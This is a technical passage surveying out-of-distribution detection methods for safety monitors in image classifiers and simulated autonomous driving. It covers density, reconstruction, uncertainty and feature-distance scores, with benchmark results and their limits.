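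The DNA test was more realistic, and the gain was smaller. The models learned from ten classes of bacteria and then had to detect classes that biologists discovered after 2016. The AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755, which was higher than the other methods in the comparison but far from reliable. The researchers also tuned the background model on other foreign data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, and a developer may not have such data.

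Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity without a second trained model. They compress the picture with an ordinary image compressor and use the size of the file to adjust the density, which also amounts to a likelihood ratio. Both repairs have blind spots of their own. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares them on a variational autoencoder trained on clothing, with these AUROCs:

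| Foreign pictures | Raw density | Background ratio | Compression-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The background ratio makes the digits detectable but barely detects the house numbers, which raw density had detected. The compression-corrected score can't detect random noise, probably because noise compresses so badly that the correction offsets its low density.

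### Typicality tests

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned the shell idea into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They estimate the model's entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training set, then measure how far the average for a batch of new inputs is from that estimate. They set the threshold using held-out ordinary data. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of ordinary batches.

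The need for batches is a serious limitation for a car, because the test assumes independent pictures and neighbouring camera frames are nearly identical.

Larger batches do not always help either. With Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 pictures had almost the same average density as the faces and an even lower test statistic, so no threshold could have flagged them without also rejecting the faces. With PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters.

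### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them, without estimating a density. A developer trains it on ordinary data and uses the reconstruction error as the score, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder may perfectly rebuild inputs far from its training data. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3), and the autoencoder may keep only one number. The best linear solution is to keep the average and return it twice. This turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.01, but returns (1,000, 1,000) with no error, although that point is much further from the training data. Bouman and Heskes prove that for any linear autoencoder, there are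 points arbitrarily far from the data that it rebuilds perfectly. They found similar failures in non-linear autoencoders on tables of numbers and on real images. Adding up alarms over time, as one aircraft interlock does, would not help with an input that the autoencoder rebuilds well in every frame.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, offer a newer version of this score. The monitor adds noise to an input, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this score can fail even with an ideal denoiser. The difference in average error between foreign and familiar inputs is the sum of two terms: a penalty for using a denoiser fitted to the wrong data, which is never negative, and how much harder the foreign inputs inherently are to denoise, which is negative when they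 are easier.

In a simple example, each input is a single number, the familiar inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise also has variance 1. The ideal denoiser halves each noisy value, and its mean squared error is 0.5. If the foreign inputs also have mean 0 but a variance of only 0.25, a denoiser made for them would have an error of 0.2. Using the denoiser made for familiar inputs adds 0.1125, for a total of 0.3125. That is still below 0.5, so the foreign inputs look more familiar because they vary less, as the house numbers do.

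Javid and colleagues also measure how strongly the denoiser's inner features respond to small changes in the noisy picture. Combining the two measurements raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method on 12 pairs of image collections. They calibrate the combined score on ordinary data alone.

These failures depend on the kind of data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports that one-step diffusion reconstruction matched or beat older methods on three anomaly benchmarks of tabular measurements. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the density inversion as rare in such tables. A density monitor may therefore suit a machine's temperature and pressure readings better than its camera images.

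### Whether the model or the method is at fault

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the method itself is flawed, because even a perfect density model can rank inputs wrongly. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models instead. They argue that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures would never produce a house number, so a house number has zero density under that distribution in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect every one.

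They also explain how a good model can rate foreign pictures as more likely than familiar ones. For example, a model might be meant to assign equal probability to each of a million familiar pictures and zero to 10,000 foreign ones. If it mistakenly moves 1% of the total probability to the foreign pictures, each of them becomes slightly more probable than each familiar one. The model would still generate familiar pictures 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on familiar test pictures would fall by only 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign pictures, moving 0.01% would be enough. Either mistake would barely change a generative model's results on the usual tests.

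Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the pictures makes every picture possible, so no density is exactly zero. For house numbers this seems a technicality, and Zhang and colleagues have the stronger argument. The point matters more for a car, where many of the inputs that worry engineers, such as thick fog, are rare but possible. Their true density is above zero, and how it compares with the density of a clear street depends on the coordinates used to represent the images.

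Better models may not solve the problem in practice, even if Zhang and colleagues are right about its cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds no strong link between a generative model's quality and its ability to detect foreign images. Zhang and colleagues lowered the density a model assigned to chosen foreign images without making it worse on its own data, but this requires knowing which foreign images to use.

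Both sides agree that a developer has to make some assumption about what foreign inputs look like. Zhang and colleagues prove that no score for single inputs beats chance against every possible foreign source. In a two-dimensional example with a density score, they move each sample from a bell-shaped cloud onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. This leaves the distribution of density scores unchanged, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell the line from the cloud.

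### Newer density methods

Researchers were still trying to fix density scores in 2026. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) disturbs each input before measuring its density, and disturbs it more if it is unlike a stored collection of ordinary examples. On standard benchmarks, familiar images then score as more likely than foreign ones, though the method relies largely on the comparison with stored examples to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

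A normalizing flow should turn an ordinary picture into something indistinguishable from random noise. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests whether the flow's output looks like noise, instead of reducing it to one density. The test works on single pictures, allows strict control of the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs, and does not favour simple pictures.

Other researchers have moved from pixels to features. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier to test whether pixels were the problem. They also prove that density is the best possible score if foreign inputs are spread uniformly, but inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates are not uniform in another, so the choice of coordinates matters here too. *Scaling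 Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a diffusion-based typicality score to the features of large pretrained networks and reports that scaling up those networks makes detection work without labels. Features are arguably a better choice of coordinates than pixels, because a network has learned them to tell objects apart, but Le Lan and Dinh's proofs apply to them as well.

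## Uncertainty: confidence and disagreement as alarms in simulated driving

An uncertainty score comes from the working network itself or from several versions of it, so unlike a density score, it needs no separate model of ordinary inputs. Driving simulators are convenient for testing such scores because researchers can let a car crash and then check whether the alarm came early enough.

### Confidence and energy

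A classifier computes one output f_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline uses the highest of these probabilities as the network's confidence. The score can be written as 1 − max p_k so that higher values are more alarming.

The energy score uses the same outputs but skips the division:

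E = −log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)).

The energy is high when no class gets a strong response. Suppose the car's network gives a frame with a car the outputs 6, 2 and 1 for car, truck and pedestrian. Its confidence is 0.976, so the first score (one minus the confidence) is 0.024, and the energy is −6.0. A frame with a bicycle gets 2, −2 and −3. The gaps between the outputs are the same, so the confidence is again 0.976 and no threshold on it can separate the two frames. The energy is −2.0, so an energy threshold of −4 would flag only the bicycle frame. This only helps if the network responds more weakly to unfamiliar objects, which the formula cannot guarantee.

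### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built on a very common type of network become more sure as inputs get further from their training data, although it would be reasonable to expect them to become less sure.

A ReLU network replaces negative values in its inner layers with zero. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, each output is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear rule in each. Take any input x and move outwards along the line αx by increasing α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each output follows

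f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. Unless two leading classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between them grows in proportion to α. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of α, and the constants are zero, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

By the theorem, confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows, for almost every direction. The only condition is that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in a region, and Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only shifts the effect to larger α. The energy score also fails wherever the largest output keeps growing, because the energy then falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar.

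The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values are bounded and no camera image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes them uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, but it can't be used to predict how confident a particular network will be about a snowy road.

They also show that some classifiers don't have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the outputs by an amount that fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every output is close to zero, so the three classes each get a probability of about a third. For ordinary networks, they propose adding noise images to the training set and teaching the network to give all classes equal probability on them. In the stronger version, the training program searches near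 each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and trains on that point. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated pictures with little effect on accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network, designed to dominate the original classes far from the data.

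### Disagreement among networks

Many driving networks output a steering angle instead of a class, so they have no softmax confidence to monitor. A developer can instead train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random values, and measure how much their answers differ. If M networks predict the angles f_1(x), …, f_M(x), with average μ(x), the score is their variance:

s(x) = (1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − μ(x))².

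According to *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), networks trained from different starting points settle on different solutions, and their disagreement reflects what the training data leave undetermined. The data force the networks to give roughly the same answer near the training examples, but not elsewhere.

Dropout gives a cheaper imitation of an ensemble. During training, many developers switch off a random share of the neurons at each step, so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. They normally leave all the neurons on afterwards. In Monte Carlo dropout, the random switching continues at run time. The monitor passes the same image through the network perhaps 32 times and uses the variance of the answers. This needs only one trained network but many passes. (Comparing several answers from a language model to the same question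 is a related idea.)

A network can be unsure for two reasons. The data may be ambiguous, so that more of the same would not settle the answer, or there may be too little data. Researchers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble can separate them if each network predicts both an angle μ_m and a variance σ_m² for how much the right angle varies in such situations. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses this split for forecasts of where pedestrians will walk:

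total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ)².

The first term, the average of the variances, measures ambiguity, and the second, the variance of the averages, measures the lack of data. For example, at a familiar fork where human drivers went left or right about equally often, three networks might all predict an angle of 0° with a variance of 25, so the first term is 25 and the second is 0. On a snowy road unlike any in their training data, they might predict −6°, 0° and 6°, each with a variance of 1, so the first term is 1 and the second is 24. The total is 25 in both cases, but only the snowy road is outside the training experience, so an envelope monitor should use the second term alone. Softmax confidence mixes both kinds of uncertainty, and experiments from 2025 suggest that uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar.

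The linear behaviour behind the ReLU theorem can help an ensemble of steering networks. If the networks' slopes differ in the outermost region, their predicted angles move apart as the input moves away from the data, so the variance grows.

### SelfOracle and the Udacity simulator

The driving studies started from SelfOracle, a monitor that uses none of these scores. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) built it in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, and its best version uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. They meant it as an outside estimate of how confident the driving network should be. Later studies use it as the method to beat.

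They tested it in a simulator from Udacity, an online-education company. Three networks had learned to steer by copying human drivers in sunny weather, on three tracks, at up to 30 miles an hour. They then added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined darkness with rain, snow or fog. The intensity rose and fell over a minute. They recorded 72 simulations of two laps each and looked for moments when the car left the road or hit something.

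To set the threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to the errors from sunny driving and chose the value at which the curve predicted 5% false alarms. They averaged the error over several frames so that one odd frame would not trigger an alarm. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. An alarm counted as correct only if its window ended more than four seconds before a crash, and as false if no crash followed.

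SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%). Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% of windows in sunny weather and 11.9% in the altered conditions. The paper's introduction lists a 1% false-alarm rate for normal driving alongside the 77%, but the results table shows 4.6% at the threshold that produced the 77%.

An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% false-alarm rate means about 55 false alarms an hour in the weather the car was trained for. The real number would be somewhat lower, because the researchers did not count repeated alarms while the car was recovering from an earlier one. At a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2%, or two to three false alarms an hour, but SelfOracle then predicted only 56% of the failures. A version that predicted each frame from the previous ones raised almost no false alarms in sunny weather but caught only about 10% of the failures.

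In altered weather, around seven in ten alarms were not followed by a crash. SelfOracle also predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the crash, which surprised the researchers. They suggest this happened because the tracks had a fairly high level of rain, snow or darkness throughout. If so, SelfOracle was mostly detecting bad weather, in which crashes were more common, rather than the approach of a particular crash.

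### Ensembles and dropout on the same tracks

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, returned to the same simulator to test ensembles and dropout. They used one of the earlier driving networks, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, and three sets of recordings with 265 failures in total. One set had extreme conditions, including darkness, and another had milder rain, fog and snow. The third had sunny weather, but the researchers had deliberately spoiled the driving network's training or design. An alarm had to come one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds.

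These are the results averaged over the three sets and the three warning times:

| Score | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct | Correct alarms in extreme weather | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 42% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 100% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 22% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 72% | 12.8 ms |

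The ensembles did better than SelfOracle overall, and the biggest difference was in the set with faulty networks. SelfOracle examines only the images, which looked normal, and it predicted 57% of the failures in that set, while the ensemble of five predicted 92%. Dropout predicted nearly as many failures overall as the ensembles, but most of its alarms were false.

According to the paper's abstract, ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. This was true of the five-network ensemble in some conditions, but in extreme weather more than half of its alarms were false. The 50-network ensemble had no false alarms in extreme weather, but it requires training and running 50 driving networks. This is feasible for DAVE-2, which takes up under 5 megabytes, but much less feasible for the large networks in current cars.

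The figures probably also overstate the monitors' performance somewhat, because Grewal and colleagues tried many ensemble sizes, dropout rates and thresholds, and report the combinations that did best on these same failures. They don't report measured false-alarm rates, so their results can't be converted into alarms per hour. For the ensembles, they give only a target, with the threshold set to produce an expected one false alarm per 1,000 windows in sunny weather.

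Both papers treat false alarms as less serious than misses, and Stocco and colleagues describe false alarms as a discomfort for the driver. Both studies analysed recordings and did not have the car respond to alarms, so they could not show whether braking or handing over control would have prevented the crash, or how a needless stop would have affected the traffic behind.

### Adding traffic

The Udacity cars only had to stay in their lane. Almost all their failures were caused by conditions unlike the sunny training laps or by faults in the network itself. In traffic, a car can collide on a clear day in a situation that looks ordinary.

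*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a SelfOracle-style autoencoder on Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly on a highway. In the other, the car crossed an intersection while five vehicles turned or crossed around it. The autoencoder learned from crash-free driving and monitored the messages between Apollo's modules, such as detected obstacles and planned paths. It was supposed to raise an alarm during the three seconds before a collision.

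The AUROC was 0.58 on the highway and 0.71 at the intersection. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per frame, the autoencoder flagged 11% of the frames that preceded a collision on the highway and 23% at the intersection. Counted by run instead of by frame, at least one alarm went off in 24 of the 25 highway runs that ended in a crash, but the reported precision of 32.4% implies that one also went off in all 50 runs that didn't. Requiring three alarming frames in a row reduced the number of crash-free runs with an alarm only to 43, and the number of crash runs with an alarm fell to 18.

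The same researchers also trained a monitor on recorded crashes. It did better, flagging 49% and 65% of the dangerous frames at the same target rate, but it isn't an envelope monitor, because it learned to recognize danger from examples of the same scenarios used in the test.

Ensembles and dropout have performed similarly poorly. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested them on modern planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. They used nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, and counted a plan as dangerous if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. The variance of the path's endpoint across five networks had an AUROC of 0.60 for one planner and 0.63 for another, where 0.50 is chance. Dropout reached 0.64 on the recordings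 and 0.50 in a simulator of near-collisions.

A simple rule that checks whether the planned path crosses the paths the planner predicts for other road users did better. It had an AUROC of 0.79 for the planner with the 0.60 result. This makes sense because the spread of the endpoints measures doubt about where the car should go, not the risk of a collision. Five networks may disagree about how far to drive down an empty road, which is harmless, or they may all plan to drive through a bus that none of them has detected.

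These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Ensemble disagreement is useful when failures come from conditions the network has not learned, as on the snowy Udacity tracks, but it gives little warning of mistakes in familiar traffic. A car on public roads will have both kinds of failure.

A monitor that waits for a warning to persist can fail to intervene when it should. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated driving monitor that needed three consecutive uncertain updates before intervening. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane, the warning did not last that long, and the car hit the pedestrian. A conventional safe-distance rule prevented the collision in the same scene. In another scene, where animals crossed the road, the uncertainty monitor never triggered, and the distance rule also failed.

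Much recent work has therefore moved to monitors trained on labelled examples of danger. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a small trained component to a model that processes images and text, and uses labelled examples to set when the alarm is raised. In new CARLA scenarios, the monitor flagged 88% to 90% of the unsafe cases. However, successive video frames resemble one another, which breaks an assumption behind the method's statistical guarantee.

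Xiong and colleagues trained their own monitor on plans labelled as dangerous or safe, and its AUROC was about 0.9 for all four planners they tested. Choosing a threshold was still difficult. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. They could not measure false alarm rates as low as one an hour, because the test recordings cover only 50 minutes of driving.

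In the near-collision simulator, the monitor's alarm triggered a fallback that braked the car to a standstill. This reduced the share of runs ending in a collision from 63.9% to 23.7%. Every run was dangerous by design, so the test could not measure the effects of unnecessary stops. The benefit depended on what the car was about to hit. The collision rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6% for stationary obstacles, from 70.0% to 14.8% for vehicles coming from the side, and from 85.2% to 55.6% for vehicles approaching head-on at speed.

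## Feature distance: measuring how far an input lies from the training set inside the network

Confidence and energy scores depend only on a network's final outputs. The car's classifier computes three outputs per frame, one for each class, but its last inner layer may have a thousand or more features, and much of the information in them is lost in the outputs. A feature-distance score compares these features with those of the training examples, so it can flag an object that the network confidently labels a car but whose features are unlike those of any car in the training set.

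### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known score of this type. A developer runs the trained network over its training set once and averages the features of each class c to get a mean μ_c. The developer also computes one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together, which records how widely the features vary around their class means and which ones vary together. For a new input x with features f(x), the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

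S(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01. A step of one unit from a class mean gives a squared distance of 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second, because the first step is one standard deviation and the second is ten. If the class mean is (0, 0) for cars and (3, 1) for trucks, an input at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 100 from the cars but only 9 from the trucks, so its score is 9.

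The covariance also helps detect inputs in the empty corners of a box monitor. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. An input one unit above the mean on both features has a squared distance of about 1.05, while an input one unit above the mean on the first and one unit below on the second has a squared distance of 20. A box around the training data would normally contain both inputs.

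A separate covariance matrix for each class would fit more closely, but few classes have enough examples to estimate it. For example, ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 features, while ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, which is too few for a class's own covariance matrix to be invertible.

Lee and colleagues justify the method with a known result. If each class's features form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape, then the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form that classifiers use. The converse doesn't follow, because a softmax classifier can work well even if its features form clouds of very different shapes.

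They tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the foreign inputs, the same pair on which raw density had failed. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the confidence score missed 67.5% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis score missed 45.5%. The Mahalanobis score missed only 3.6% when they used a weighted sum of distances from several layers and slightly changed each picture to bring it closer to its nearest class. In practice, that change helps separate ordinary pictures from foreign ones.

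The multi-layer version did much worse in the OpenOOD benchmark. On the harder out-of-distribution images for CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the last layer alone. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, list the 2018 paper among those that tuned their settings on test data.

### Repairing the distance

The Mahalanobis score often fails on foreign inputs that resemble the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced this failure to uninformative directions in feature space. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. The foreign images differed clearly from the training images in the 120 directions where the features varied most. They were similar to the training images in the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total distance.

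For example, 500 directions that carry no useful information each add about 1 to the squared distance of any input, and their total has a standard deviation of about 32. A foreign object four standard deviations out in one informative direction adds only 16, which is hard to distinguish from that variation.

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to the whole training set. In the uninformative directions, the class clouds and the overall cloud are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. In the informative direction, the overall cloud is much wider because it spans all the classes, so most of the 16 remains. The relative score is a likelihood ratio, like the background correction for density models. It raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR pair and from 0.53 to 0.69 on bacterial DNA.

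In the DNA test, the plain Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.66 early in training to 0.53 later, even as the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. A developer who improves the classifier could therefore make its monitor nearly useless without realising. The relative score did not have this problem, but the plain score did slightly better on a large pretrained network that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

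Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian clouds after a statistical test showed that the features within each class were not normally distributed. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and score an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training picture from making all inputs near it look familiar.

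Replacing the Mahalanobis score with the nearest-neighbour score reduced the average FPR95 from 37.9% to 29.2% on five datasets unlike the training data. The nearest-neighbour score missed fewer pictures of places (48%, compared with 84%) but more house numbers (28%, compared with 9%). It also requires storing the features of every training example, which takes about 10 gigabytes for ResNet-50 and ImageNet, compared with 25 megabytes for the class means and shared covariance that the Mahalanobis score uses.

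Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined features with outputs, because each source lacks something. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any output, so no score based on outputs can detect a change along them. Some feature scores, on the other hand, ignore which class the input resembles. ViM finds the directions in which the training features mainly vary and measures r(x), the length of whatever part of the new input's features lies outside them. It then adds the energy score E(x):

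S(x) = α r(x) + E(x).

The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. In the earlier energy example, the frame with a car had an energy of −6.0 and the frame with a bicycle had −2.0. If α is 2 and both frames have an ordinary r of 3, the car scores 0 and the bicycle 4. A strange vehicle might produce the same outputs as the car, and so the same energy, but have an r of 7, which gives it a score of 8. A threshold of 2 catches both the bicycle, which r alone would miss, and the strange vehicle, which energy alone would miss.

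### The OpenOOD comparison

The figures in these papers are hard to compare because each paper used its own networks and foreign pictures. OpenOOD tests about 40 methods on the same networks and pictures. For ImageNet, it divides the foreign pictures into a near group and a far group. The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected pictures. The far group consists of iNaturalist (wildlife), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs from Flickr).

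In the CIFAR benchmarks, near pictures resemble the training data more than far ones do, as their name suggests. But resemblance is hard to define with 1,000 ImageNet categories, so Zhang and colleagues grouped these collections by how difficult they were for detectors. Some gap between near and far results therefore follows from the grouping itself.

These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

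| Score | Computed from | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in top label | Outputs | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | Outputs | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | Both | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | Outputs, after simplifying features | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH deletes a large share of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest before the network computes its outputs. Density models are missing because, according to Zhang and colleagues, nobody had shown that they work on data as varied as ImageNet.

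Plain Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on the near group. Nearest neighbours and ViM scored higher than simple confidence on far pictures but lower on near ones. ASH was the best of these scores on both groups, but on CIFAR-10's near group it reached only 0.75, compared with 0.88 for simple confidence. Nearest neighbours did best there among methods that need no retraining, with 0.91. No method was best on every test, and the public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six separate rankings.

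Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled pictures of familiar categories to the ordinary test set. Most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC on the near group, and the AUROC of simple confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61. But the network classified only 54% of the enlarged set correctly, so many of the alarms that the benchmark counts as false may have been on misclassified pictures.

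### Large pretrained networks

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues also tested two large pretrained models. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, detected far pictures much better than a network of the same size trained on ImageNet, but its results on near pictures were mixed. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled pictures, was better on both.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 44 ImageNet networks and the same five foreign collections. The next table gives the average FPR95 for one of these networks, a medium-sized ConvNeXt V2 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more categories than the standard 1,000.

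| Score | Near pictures missed | Far pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in top label | 51% | 27% |
| Energy | 39% | 19% |
| Mahalanobis | 42% | 14% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41% | 16% |
| Nearest neighbour | 50% | 19% |
| ViM | 37% | 12% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 35% | 12% |

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. With a ResNet-50, the best of 16 scores missed 49.5% of the foreign pictures across the five collections. With EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the test, simple confidence missed only 27.0%, and the best score missed 17.7%.

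Pretraining explains much of this. The ConvNeXt V2 network missed 21.0% with the normalised score, while a version trained without ImageNet-21K missed 37.5%. However, the SSB-hard categories come from ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained network had already seen pictures of them, and they were new only to its final list of 1,000 labels. That earlier exposure can't explain all of the improvement, because misses on NINCO also halved, from 44.7% to 22.4%. But the benchmark no longer clearly tests whether an envelope monitor can do its job of detecting inputs outside the network's training experience.

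Müller and Hein introduced the normalised score in the table to fix plain Mahalanobis distance, which worked well on some networks and badly on others that were just as accurate. On NINCO, the plain distance missed 31.3% of pictures with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2, a better classifier. The cause was the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more in SwinV2, both within and between classes, than it would in Gaussian clouds. Pictures with short feature vectors got low scores whether they were familiar or not.

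A black or single-coloured picture often produces weak responses throughout the network, which make its feature vector short. Plain Mahalanobis distance with SwinV2 failed on 10 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, where failing means missing at least 10% of the images of that kind. The density models had a similar weakness and rated a picture of one flat colour as extremely probable. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance eliminated all 10 failures and reduced SwinV2's misses on NINCO to 31.3%.

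Normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best score on 30 of the 44 networks, but on ResNet-50 normalising the distance made it slightly worse. ASH, the best score on the 2023 ResNet-50, missed 90.7% of foreign pictures on average, while a score with no information would miss 95%. A developer who changes the network therefore has to test the monitor again.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance used in the distance. With a small network, this raised the average AUROC on out-of-distribution images close to the training set from 0.69 to 0.80. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised score and also uses the distances to the other classes, because the distance to the nearest class alone leaves out useful information. Researchers also apply feature distances to text.

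### What an interlock needs beyond the benchmark

Diers and Pigorsch (2022) emphasise in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that a machine in service needs more than a score, because it has to make a yes-or-no decision. The developer must set the threshold without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. OpenOOD, however, lets researchers tune a method's settings on unfamiliar validation images. For ImageNet, these come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test collections, although the validation and test categories don't overlap.

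The developer has to measure the Mahalanobis score's false alarm rate on calibration data, because a threshold calculated from theory assumes that the features are Gaussian. If they were, the squared distance of an ordinary input from its own class would follow a chi-squared distribution, and a threshold of about 1,250 for SwinV2's 1,024 features would give at most one false alarm per million inputs. But Müller and Hein found many more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce, so the real rate could be far higher.

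FPR95 allows a 5% false-alarm rate, which is far too high for a car. The car manufacturer's limit is about 1.4 false alarms per million frames. By a rough calculation, a monitor using normalised Mahalanobis distance on ConvNeXt V2 would miss more than 99% of near pictures and about 97% of far ones at that limit, compared with 35% and 12% at the benchmark's threshold. The calculation assumes that the scores of ordinary and foreign pictures follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the benchmark's miss rates are still a poor guide to performance at a threshold that a car could use.

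Combining evidence over successive frames could recover some of this, but OpenOOD consists of unrelated photographs, so it can't be used to measure how much. Some foreign inputs also have the same features as ordinary ones, and no feature score can separate the two, however many frames it combines.

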